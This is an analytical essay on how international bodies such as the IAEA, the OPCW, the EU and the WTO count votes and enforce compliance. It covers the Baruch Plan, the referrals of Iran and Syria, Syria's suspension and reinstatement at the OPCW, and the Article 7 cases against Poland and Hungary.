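Some people at the time thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, US secretary of commerce until September 1946, called the veto issue irrelevant and said the United States should never have raised it, in remarks reprinted in Papers Past's *WALLACE AGAIN*. Baruch told a press conference that Wallace's account of the plan was "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

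The argument that the veto was irrelevant rests on the same danger that helped justify it, a war between great powers. Countries willing to fight the Soviet Union over a seized atomic plant would hardly have needed an order from the Council. The Commission's report noted that a grave violation might trigger the right of self-defence, which the Charter lets states use before the Council has acted.

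That argument is convincing for the worst offences by the strongest states, but much less so for other cases. Several of the offences Baruch listed, such as interfering with the Authority's work, could have carried milder penalties than war, like the loss of nuclear supplies. An embargo on a small country caught building a bomb would not have started a world war either, yet a permanent member could have vetoed it to protect an ally.

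Soviet behaviour also suggests that the veto mattered. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission* describes it as a reassurance to Soviet leaders against a "usually hostile majority" in the Security Council. Nine of the Council's eleven members had just voted for the American report in the Commission, and a Council decision then needed only seven votes. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have had to trust this majority to decide both what counted as a violation and how to punish it. It could reasonably have feared a false or exaggerated accusation, and sanctions that hurt it without leading to war.

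American officials disagreed about how important punishment was. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, advised Baruch that fear of punishment was the only promising way to make governments comply, and that a majority of the Security Council must be able to impose punishment automatically. His advice is in the State Department's atomic energy files. That autumn, Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, insisted on a clear distinction between enforcement and inspection, according to *Memorandum of Conversation*, by his colleague Ross.

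Baruch's design gave Acheson's distinction some support. Under it, only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, so any other such plant would have been, in the words of *The Baruch Plan*, "an unambiguous danger signal". Governments would have had that warning even if the Council could not agree on a response. Removing the veto would have made a lawful collective response more likely, especially against smaller states, but punishing a great power would still have been dangerous.

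### The other reasons the plan failed

The two governments also disagreed about whether disarmament or international control should come first. Under the American plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each following a further step in international control, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, reports that neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. Each sequence favoured the government proposing it. The American plan preserved the US monopoly while the stages lasted, and Leahy wanted no limit on bomb production until inspection had proved effective. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

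Inspection was another obstacle. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission* argues that Soviet leaders saw the exclusion of foreign observers as one of their most important defences. Baruch's Authority would have prospected for uranium on Soviet territory and managed Soviet plants. A treaty that gave the Authority these powers would have ended Soviet secrecy even if it kept the veto. The same article observes that Gromyko could discuss the veto clause within five days of Baruch's speech but was not prepared to discuss the substance of the plan, so the veto may have been the easiest objection to make rather than the most important.

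It is also doubtful that the Soviet government wanted an agreement. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union continued its crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States expanded its own arsenal. The Department of Energy's *international control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. A compromise on the veto would have removed one Soviet objection but probably would not have saved the plan.

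### How the IAEA divides the work

When governments returned to nuclear control in the 1950s, they proposed a much weaker agency than Baruch had. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) report in *Atoms for Peace* that 82 states took part in the 1956 conference on the IAEA's Statute and that all of them supported the text. The agency would promote civil nuclear energy and check that states did not use its help for military purposes. It could also inspect a country's other activities if that country asked, but it would not take over any country's plants. Today's calls for an "IAEA for AI" therefore refer to this weaker kind of agency.

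The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gave the inspectors much more to do. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as *safeguards*, on all their nuclear material. It exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. The question that divided Baruch and Gromyko, how to punish a great power for breaking the rules, therefore seldom arises.

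The Statute of the IAEA separates fact-finding from judgment. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The 35 states on the Board then decide whether non-compliance has occurred. If they find that it has, the Board must call on the state to correct it and report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend nuclear assistance from the agency or its members and call for the return of materials and equipment.

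| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance finding, and referral to the Security Council | Board | Simple majority of those present and voting |
| Cutting assistance, or calling for the return of materials | Board | Simple majority of those present and voting |
| Amount of the budget | Board, then General Conference | Two thirds of those present and voting in each |
| Choice of Director General | Board, then approval by the General Conference | Two thirds in the Board |
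| Suspension of membership rights | General Conference, if the Board recommends it | Two thirds of those present and voting |

The Statute requires a two-thirds vote of the Board only for the amount of the budget, but the Board can add other matters by simple majority and applies the higher threshold to the choice of Director General. Finding a country in noncompliance therefore takes fewer votes than approving the budget. More coercive decisions usually need more votes, but a finding by itself imposes no penalty on the accused state, whereas a budget takes money from every member. Suspension requires two thirds of the General Conference, which is larger than the Board, and applies only to "persistent" violators.

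The Board's own penalties are weak against a country with its own uranium and enrichment plants. The agency's founders wrote Article XII.C for "recipient" states, which receive nuclear supplies through the agency and so have more to lose if those supplies are withdrawn. Referral to the Security Council is therefore the Board's most serious step against a country that needs little help.

The Statute also limits who can block a referral. The General Conference approves most of the agency's reports to the UN, but not reports of non-compliance. An accused state that sits on the Board can still vote, but it has only one of 35 votes and no veto. A valid vote requires two thirds of the Board, or 24 members, to be present. If only 24 are present and all vote, 13 could refer a country to the Security Council.

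### The votes on Iran and Syria

The Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, each time using one resolution for the finding and another for the referral. It did both in a single resolution for Syria.

| Date | Board decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran: non-compliance finding | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
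| 4 February 2006 | Iran: referral | 27 | 3 | 5 | In favour |
| 9 June 2011 | Syria: non-compliance finding and referral | 17 | 6 | 11 | Against |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran: non-compliance finding | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran: demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
| 9 September 2026 | Iran: referral | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

The 2005 finding concerned nuclear work that Iran had hidden from the agency for many years. Only Venezuela voted against it, and the resolution left the timing of a referral open. Iran then broke the agency's seals at its Natanz enrichment site and restarted work there. Before the Board met in February 2006, the foreign ministers of all five permanent members had agreed that it should report Iran. Russia and China voted for the referral, and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against it.

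The later finding followed a long investigation into uranium traces inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. The Board adopted it on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined soon afterwards. According to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board needed another resolution to refer this breach to the Council. Britain, France, Germany and the United States did not obtain one until fifteen months later.

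Meanwhile, Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites or account for its enriched uranium. In a June 2026 resolution, the IAEA Board demanded both and regretted that Iran had done nothing to remedy its non-compliance for a year (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger opposed the referral to the UN Security Council in September. One Board member could not vote because it was behind on its contributions (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

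These delays seem inconsistent with the word "shall" in Article XII.C, which appears to require a report once the Board has found non-compliance, but the article sets no deadline. The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT also gives the Board more freedom, since it "may" report a state if the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. In practice, a country's accusers have had to win one vote on whether it broke the rules and another on whether to tell the Security Council. The gap between the votes can be useful because it gives the accused time to comply and other governments time to negotiate, and it also lets a majority choose when to escalate.

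The Board's way of counting votes has mattered most for Syria. The country was accused of secretly building a reactor at Dair Alzour, in the east, which Israel destroyed in 2007. Because the Board ignores abstentions, the votes of 17 of its 35 members were enough to refer Syria. The resolution would have failed if the rules had required a majority of all members. It would also have failed if all 11 abstainers had voted against it, because the vote would then have been tied at 17.

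Requiring two thirds of members present and voting would not have changed any of the six results. If the rule had required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the 2006 referral would have passed. The September 2026 referral received 23 votes in favor.

### What the Security Council did next

After the 2006 referral, the Security Council issued an agreed statement in late March calling on Iran to cooperate. In July it adopted a resolution requiring Iran to suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed sanctions, which it tightened several times up to 2010. Russia and China voted for all of these resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out that the sanctions followed Iran's failure to comply with the earlier demand. The Board's referral therefore led to gradually increasing pressure from the Council itself.

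After the referral of Syria in June 2011, the Council held a closed briefing the following month but adopted nothing. Russia and China had voted against the referral in Vienna, and either could have vetoed a resolution against Syria in New York.

The September 2026 referral has so far followed the Syrian pattern. The day after the Board's vote, the Council's Iran sanctions committee was still unable to work and had not met in the year since it was re-established, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. China and Russia deny that the UN sanctions returned in 2025, and so deny that the committee has anything to supervise. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts meant to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members had voted in favour, The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to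 extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports. Two weeks later the General Assembly debated the veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes, but the Assembly could not revive the mandate.

On 27 October the Council heard from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General. Eleven members supported the agenda, Russia and China voted against it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). The vote was procedural, so no veto applied. Grossi told members that the agency still could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). The referral had helped bring the agency's evidence before the Council, but a majority could take it no further.

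Seven weeks is too short to judge the outcome by speed alone, since at the same point in 2006 the Council had not issued its first statement. The difference is that Russia and China supported the 2006 referral and call the 2026 one unlawful. The size of the Board's majority is a much weaker guide to the outcome, since the 23 votes in 2026 were more than the 22 that had found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. In all three referrals, the Council's response matched how Russia and China had voted on the Board, which is unsurprising because the same governments decide both votes. Their relations with the West had also changed for reasons unrelated to nuclear inspections, so the three cases do not show that a better-argued referral would have made a difference.

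### Is a finding worth making without a penalty?

Supporters of the 2026 referral gave reasons beyond the prospect of new sanctions. Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the IAEA, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, said it was necessary to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". If the Board had done nothing after a formal finding and more than a year without access, other governments might have concluded that they could refuse inspectors without consequence. The finding also stays on record despite any veto, so governments can cite it and the Council can return to it if its politics change.

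The IAEA's reports may matter more when the Security Council is blocked. The National notes that, with no UN expert panel at work, the agency remains the main independent body reporting on Iran's nuclear programme. A Security Council veto cannot stop the IAEA's Board of Governors from asking the Director General for another report or publishing another finding.

Sceptics think the Board is using up its authority and achieving little. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in an interview in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). He expected Russia and China to ensure that Western pressure "hits a wall" in the Council. If every referral ends this way, governments that hide nuclear work will have less reason to fear one. Inspectors also depend on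 the accused state for access, which it can restrict in response to a hostile vote.

The clearest evidence of that drawback comes from 2006, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol within days of the first referral. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places than ordinary safeguards do. Iran had been applying it voluntarily, so the agency had no legal power to demand the access it lost.

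The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is harder to interpret. Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025, after the non-compliance finding but also after the air strikes. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the reasons as the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety. Before the September 2026 vote, Iran threatened to retaliate if the Board referred it. Seven weeks after the vote, Iran was still refusing inspectors access to the bombed sites, as it had before, but they continued to work at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The agency had gained no important access from the second referral, and there was little sign that it had lost any.

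A country can therefore punish the agency for a referral by withdrawing access it gave voluntarily, but it has less to withdraw if it has already shut inspectors out. As far as access is concerned, the case for referral is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2006, although the Council was much more likely to act in 2006. Waiting until access has collapsed avoids losing cooperation, but may leave the Board with less evidence to send.

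### The charge of politicisation

Iran says that the Board has turned a technical agency into what its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called a "political tool". China, Russia and Iran jointly argued in September 2026 that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Iran's mission also complained that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually", but this complaint is weak because the Statute provides for majority votes and gives no member the right to insist on consensus. The charge of politicisation has more substance, because inspectors can establish whether uranium traces are present, but governments decide whether a country's explanation is good enough and what to do about it.

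Iran's most serious argument concerns the timing of the 2025 finding. In a letter to Board members' foreign ministers before the June 2026 vote, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, recalled that attacks on his country had followed the finding within 24 hours. He asked whether the agency was again providing political cover for hostile action, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The sequence does not show that the finding caused the attacks. But when a Board majority declares non-compliance, it can help a government justify force that the Security Council has not approved, even though Article XII.C gives no such permission.

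Iran also maintains that inspectors cannot do their work because of the attacks, rather than any breach of its own. Najafi said that safe access to the damaged facilities was "materially impossible". Vesti Kavkaza reports that Russia, speaking for all three governments at a Board session, said inspections could fully resume only once hostilities and threats had ended and Iran had received guarantees against further attacks.

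This does not address the original finding, which concerned Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019, years before the strikes. Grossi has also told the Council that Iran denied inspectors access to sites the attacks had not damaged, and that they had been available to return for many months. He argues that no state can suspend its legal obligations on its own. Jennifer Locetta, an American representative at the UN, added that inspectors had managed to work in Ukraine throughout the war there.

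These replies answer Iran's complaint of unequal treatment less well. At the October meeting, Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused the Council of a "double standard" that shielded the aggressor and criticised the victim, according to Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026). The United States can veto any Council measure against its own strikes or Israel's, just as Russia and China can veto new sanctions on Iran. That inequality would remain even if the Board's finding were accurate.

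The Board could address the suspicion over timing by treating a referral as the automatic result of a finding, as the word "shall" in Article XII.C suggests. The accusers could then no longer delay a referral until it suited them. But each vote on the facts would also become a vote on escalation, which might turn some abstentions into votes against. If every abstainer had voted no on the findings against Iran, the 2005 finding would still have passed by 22 votes to 13 and the 2025 finding by 19 to 14, though three supporters changing sides would then have defeated the 2025 finding.

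## Different thresholds at each step of escalation: chemical weapons and the European Union

The IAEA's Board uses the same simple majority to find that a country has broken the rules and to report it to the Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the European Union divide the process from warning to penalty into more stages, and the voting rule changes along the way. The OPCW has imposed a penalty once, on Syria. EU institutions have started the process twice, against Poland and Hungary, but the member governments never held even the first formal vote.

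### Two ways of counting two thirds

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the OPCW checks that its members comply. All 193 member states can vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. The Conference elects 41 of them to an Executive Council for two-year terms.

No state has a permanent seat on the Executive Council. Russia lost its seat in 2023, when it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed, and has failed to regain one in every election since, most recently in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Even without a penalty, a great power can therefore lose its vote in the body that would first judge it, though it keeps its vote in the Conference.

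Under Article VIII of the Convention, the Executive Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, and the Conference by two thirds of the members present and voting. The Council therefore needs 28 votes, so any 14 members can block a decision. In the Conference, delegates must first seek consensus, and if they fail, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours so they can try again. The quorum is a majority of the members, or 97 states. If only 97 attend and all vote, 65 states, about a third of the membership, can carry a decision.

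### From a request to a referral

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out how pressure on a state can increase. The Executive Council first asks the state to correct a problem by a deadline. If the state does not, the Conference can, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend its rights. Where banned activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as an embargo. In cases of "particular gravity", the Conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. If the case is also urgent, the Executive Council can do this itself.

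| Step | Who decides | Votes needed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to correct a breach | Executive Council | 28 of 41 | 14 members |
| Suspension of rights | Conference, on the Executive Council's recommendation | Two thirds of those present and voting | 14 Executive Council members, or more than a third of those voting in the Conference |
| Recommendation of collective measures | Conference | Two thirds of those present and voting | More than a third of those voting |
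| Referral to the UN | Conference | Two thirds of those present and voting | More than a third of those voting |
| Urgent referral to the UN | Executive Council | 28 of 41 | 14 members |

The required share is two thirds at every step, however severe the measure. The early request can be harder to adopt than the later penalty, because abstentions count against the request but not against the penalty. The Convention also gives the OPCW no power to order an embargo, so a binding one depends on the Security Council.

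### Inspections that go ahead unless the Council objects

OPCW inspectors mostly visit sites that governments have declared. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects a breach can request a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory. The accused state may have only 12 hours' warning before the inspectors reach its border. It cannot refuse them, but it can negotiate how much they see of sensitive areas.

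The Executive Council has 12 hours after receiving the request to call off the inspection. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains that this takes three quarters of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. That means 31 of the 41 members, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 don't vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, they still count towards the 41, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

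This is a reverse vote, like those used in trade disputes. Under the usual rule of 28 votes in favour, 14 members could have protected an accused state by not voting, and a long debate would have given that state time to move the evidence.

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, even though the voting rule makes one easy to start and difficult to stop. Governments probably fear the consequences of an inspection. If inspectors found nothing, a guilty state could claim that they had cleared it. The accuser might also have to reveal secret intelligence to tell inspectors where to look, and could face a request against one of its own sites in return. If the Executive Council concludes afterwards that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

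*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection after the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. They launched air strikes a week later instead, and the article questions their choice of one of the targets. An inspection would have been a more lawful way to find out what was at that site, but it would not have been quick in a war zone. The OPCW team that went to Syria that month had to wait a week to enter Douma.

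### The vote to name attackers

Until November 2017, a joint team from the UN and the OPCW identified who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team needed a Security Council mandate, which ended after Russia vetoed its renewal. OPCW investigators could still establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but they had no authority to say who.

In June 2018 the United Kingdom asked a special session of the Conference to give OPCW staff the task of identifying who carried out chemical attacks. The proposal needed 71 votes and passed by 82 to 24. Russia argued that the treaty gave the OPCW no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame. Supporters cited the Conference's general duty to promote the treaty's purpose. The treaty does not mention attribution, which supports Russia's reading, but a body responsible for compliance can do little about a chemical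 attack if it cannot say who carried it out.

The vote greatly reduced Russia's power to obstruct. Russia alone had ended the joint team's work in the Security Council, but in the Conference the opponents would have needed 42 votes to defeat the 82 supporters. The new Investigation and Identification Team could then publish its findings without asking governments to approve them.

Governments may soon have to decide how far this power extends beyond Syria. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, the United Kingdom called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. A Ukrainian report had concluded that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the Convention prohibits.

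### How abstentions decided Syria's suspension

The new team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the Syrian town of al-Lataminah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose any remaining chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. The vote was 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. The decision needed 28 votes in favour, so two supporters could have defeated it by abstaining.

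Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria met none of the demands. France, on behalf of 46 countries, then proposed suspending Syria, the Oman Observer reported. The Conference adopted the proposal on 21 April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria voted against it; nothing in the Convention stops an accused state from voting on its own suspension.

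| Basis of the count | Total | Two thirds | Result with 87 in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against (the actual rule) | 102 | 68 | Passes |
| Votes and abstentions | 136 | 91 | Fails by 4 |
| All member states | 193 | 129 | Fails by 42 |

The suspension passed easily under the actual rule but would have failed under either of the other rules. The abstainers could have blocked it only if at least 29 of the 34 had voted against. Their abstentions show only that they were unwilling to oppose the suspension openly. If abstentions had counted towards the total, some abstainers might have voted in favour, and the supporters, only four votes short, would have lobbied them harder.

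Syria lost its vote in both bodies and its rights to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office. It remained a member with all its duties, including accepting inspections. The OPCW had never punished a member in this way before, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Despite the penalty, Bashar al-Assad's government was still withholding weapons and records when rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

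### How Syria got its vote back

The Conference's 2021 decision allowed Syria to regain its rights only after the OPCW's Director-General reported that it had completed everything the Executive Council had demanded in 2020. Syria's new government opened sites, handed over documents and, in June 2026, added previously hidden weapons and facilities to the country's declaration. But Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW staff had raised were still open at the end of that month.

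Member states had already found a way round the condition. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference allowed the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", and declared that this set no precedent. The Executive Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar proposed the decision, which had 66 co-sponsors according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). Syria can now vote and stand for election again, while inspectors continue to work through the unresolved issues.

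Restoring Syria's vote early removed some of the pressure on it to finish the work. It also gave other members a reason to keep cooperating with a government that had inherited the weapons rather than used them. Because the change followed the fall of Assad, it is weak evidence that losing its vote persuades a government to disarm. It does show that a minority can block the lifting of a penalty, since 14 members of the Executive Council could have kept Syria suspended if the decision had gone to a vote.

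### Article 7 of the EU Treaty

In Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU's 27 member states commit to democracy, the rule of law and human rights. Article 7 sets out what happens if one does not respect these values. The accused state cannot vote at any stage, and the other governments leave it out when they calculate the majority.

| Step | Who decides | Votes needed among the other 26 states | Who can stop it |
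|---|---|---|---|
| Finding "a clear risk of a serious breach", or making recommendations to the state | Council of the EU (ministers) | Four fifths: 21 states | 6 states |
| Finding "a serious and persistent breach" | European Council (national leaders) | Unanimity, though an abstention does not block | 1 state voting against |
| Suspending rights, including the right to vote | Council of the EU (ministers) | 72 per cent of states, or 19, with at least 65 per cent of their population | 8 states, or states with more than 35 per cent of the population |

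The European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose either finding, and so can a third of the member states. The European Parliament can propose only the finding of a risk, but ministers and leaders need its consent for either finding. The ministers must also hear the accused government before they find a risk.

In the EU, the treaty requires unanimity when the leaders decide whether a member state has committed a serious breach, so a single ally of the accused state can block that finding. Once the leaders have made it, the ministers can suspend the state's rights by qualified majority, and they can adjust or lift the penalty in the same way. LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) makes the common mistake of applying the unanimity rule to the suspension of rights instead of the finding of a breach.

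Requiring more votes for the finding than for the penalties seems to contradict the expectation that more coercive decisions need more votes, because the finding itself imposes no penalty. But it lets a smaller majority impose penalties later, so a government that votes for the finding is in effect consenting in advance to penalties it may oppose. The great powers made much the same argument in 1945 to defend their veto over investigations.

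The drawback is that governments can decide a question of fact out of political loyalty. A government that accepts the evidence but thinks a suspension too harsh cannot vote for the finding without risking one. At the OPCW, investigators named Syria's air force without governments voting on whether they were right. Governments then voted only on what to demand and how to punish. The EU could not copy this completely, since whether a country respects democracy is much more a matter of judgment than whether a soil sample contains sarin. But its leaders could leave the assessment to judges or independent experts and decide only the penalties themselves.

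### How Poland and Hungary protected each other

The Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, over laws that weakened the independence of its courts. The European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018, citing corruption, pressure on judges and the media, and the treatment of minorities and migrants. Each government promised to vote against punishing the other.

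The treaty excludes a state only from votes on its own case. Poland could therefore vote on Hungary's case and Hungary on Poland's, so each could block a decision against the other at the stage that required unanimity. Taking the cases one after the other would not have helped, since the first would have needed the vote of the government awaiting the second. The law professor Kim Lane Scheppele argued in 2016 that the EU could not credibly threaten Poland without also acting against Hungary. Excluding every accused state from both votes would have stopped the two governments from protecting each other, but the treaty does not provide for this. Such a rule would also have given a majority a reason to bring weak cases to deprive a dissenting government of its vote.

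Even that change would have failed if a third government had sympathised with the accused. After Poland changed government in late 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would never agree to punish Hungary. At the OPCW, the accused state could vote on its own suspension but still lost, because no single vote could block the decision. Preventing one ally from blocking a case therefore matters more than excluding the accused from the vote.

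The unanimity rule only partly explains the lack of action. Blocking a finding of a clear risk takes six states, so two could not have done it. Ministers could have voted on that finding, or on recommendations, in either case, but they held hearings for years and never did. Some governments may have doubted that they had the votes, and others may have preferred not to judge a partner whose support they needed on other matters. A finding of risk would have carried no penalty, but it would have put on record that at least four fifths of governments saw a clear risk.

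The outcome of the Parliament's vote against Hungary depended on how abstentions were counted, as it did in the vote on Syria. Members voted 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions. The treaty requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. The 448 votes in favour were 69 per cent of the total without the abstentions but 65 per cent with them. Hungary asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the result, arguing that abstentions were votes cast, but the court rejected the challenge in 2021.

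Governments eventually put pressure on Hungary through a rule with a lower threshold. Under a regulation that protects the EU budget, an ordinary qualified majority of ministers, which is 15 of the 27 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, can suspend payments. In December 2022 they suspended about 6.3 billion euros for Hungary, and neither Poland nor Hungary could veto it. The regulation covers only breaches that threaten the EU's money, so it cannot replace Article 7 for breaches such as an attack on press freedom.

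According to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*, Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian socialist in the European Parliament, argues that this money kept Viktor Orbán's government in power and that he lost soon after it stopped. But Orbán lost more than three years after the suspension, and voters had other complaints, so the money can be only part of the explanation. Still, the suspension cost his government money, which eight years of Article 7 proceedings had not done.

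### Ending the case against Hungary

The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, after Poland's new government began to restore the independence of the courts. Hungary's case is still open, although Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in the April 2026 election. According to tportal, by November his government had changed more than a hundred laws and the EU had released billions of euros in frozen funds.

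The Commission cannot end the Hungarian case because it did not start it. Its justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said in October that the decision was up to the Parliament, or to the ministers if they chose to conclude their own discussions, according to Европейская правда's *В Еврокомиссии напомнили, что не могут сами прекратить процедуру против Венгрии* (2026). The Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to close the case.

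The centre-right European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, includes Magyar's party and maintains in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breaches EU values. In the HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values*, Hungarian civil society groups welcome the reforms but call them "far from comprehensive". In September the government had still not repealed a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition. Repeal is one of the criteria set by Tineke Strik, the Parliament's lead member on the case.

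When the Parliament debated the case on 24 November, the socialists, the greens and the left urged caution. The liberals' position was less clear. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) reports that the liberal Sophie Wilmès suggested reconsidering the case to encourage Hungary, without giving it "a blank cheque". However, tportal expected her group not to support closure yet. The parties furthest to the right, including Orbán's, have opposed the procedure from the start and are likely to vote to end it.

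tportal expects the vote in December, although Strik had expected her report only in early 2027. LB.ua puts the threshold at 480 of the 719 members, which is correct only if everyone votes. The European People's Party has 184 members and the three groups to its right almost 200, so together they are about 100 short of that figure. If the rule that the court upheld in 2021 also applies to closing a case, the same 380 or so votes would be enough as long as no more than 190 members voted against. The socialists and liberals could then end the case by abstaining, without having to declare that Hungary had done enough.

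## Penalties that take effect unless members stop them: the WTO and the Iran sanctions

Poland and Hungary escaped punishment under Article 7 because other governments had to vote for a penalty and never did. At the WTO, by contrast, a ruling against a member and the trade retaliation that may follow take effect unless the members agree by consensus to stop them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In both cases, governments that could no longer veto the penalty found another decision they could block.

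### How the losing state lost its veto

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed most world trade from 1948 until the WTO took over in 1995. Under the GATT, members had to agree by consensus both to set up a panel of experts to judge a dispute and to adopt the panel's report. As *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains, an accused state could therefore block a ruling against itself. Retaliation also needed the members' approval, which they gave only once, in 1952.

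GATT members adopted 80 per cent of panel reports, according to Rubini (2021), even though the losing government could veto them and had an incentive to do so. A government that expected to bring its own cases had reason not to undermine the system. But the figure excludes complaints that governments never brought because they expected a veto, and panels may have softened some rulings to make them acceptable to the loser.

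The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* gave these decisions to a Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat. It also reversed the voting rule for three of them, so that they now go ahead unless there is a consensus against them. Rejecting a ruling therefore requires the agreement of the state that won, which makes adoption practically automatic.

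| Decision | Rule | If governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | Reverse vote, at the second meeting at the latest | The panel goes ahead |
| Choosing the panel's members | Agreement between the two sides | After 20 days, either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose |
| Adopting a ruling | Reverse vote | The ruling takes effect |
| Setting a deadline to comply | Approval by the members, or agreement between the two sides | An arbitrator sets it |
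| Authorising retaliation | Reverse vote | Retaliation goes ahead, and an arbitrator settles any dispute about the amount |
| Appointing appeal judges | Ordinary consensus | The seat stays empty |

Only the appointment of appeal judges has no default that lets a case continue.

### One dispute from complaint to repeal

In 2009 the United States began requiring most food shops to label meat with its country of origin. Canada and Mexico complained that the rule reduced the number and value of the cattle and pigs they sold there, because American meat companies had to keep foreign animals separate. The Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* covers the case through its end.

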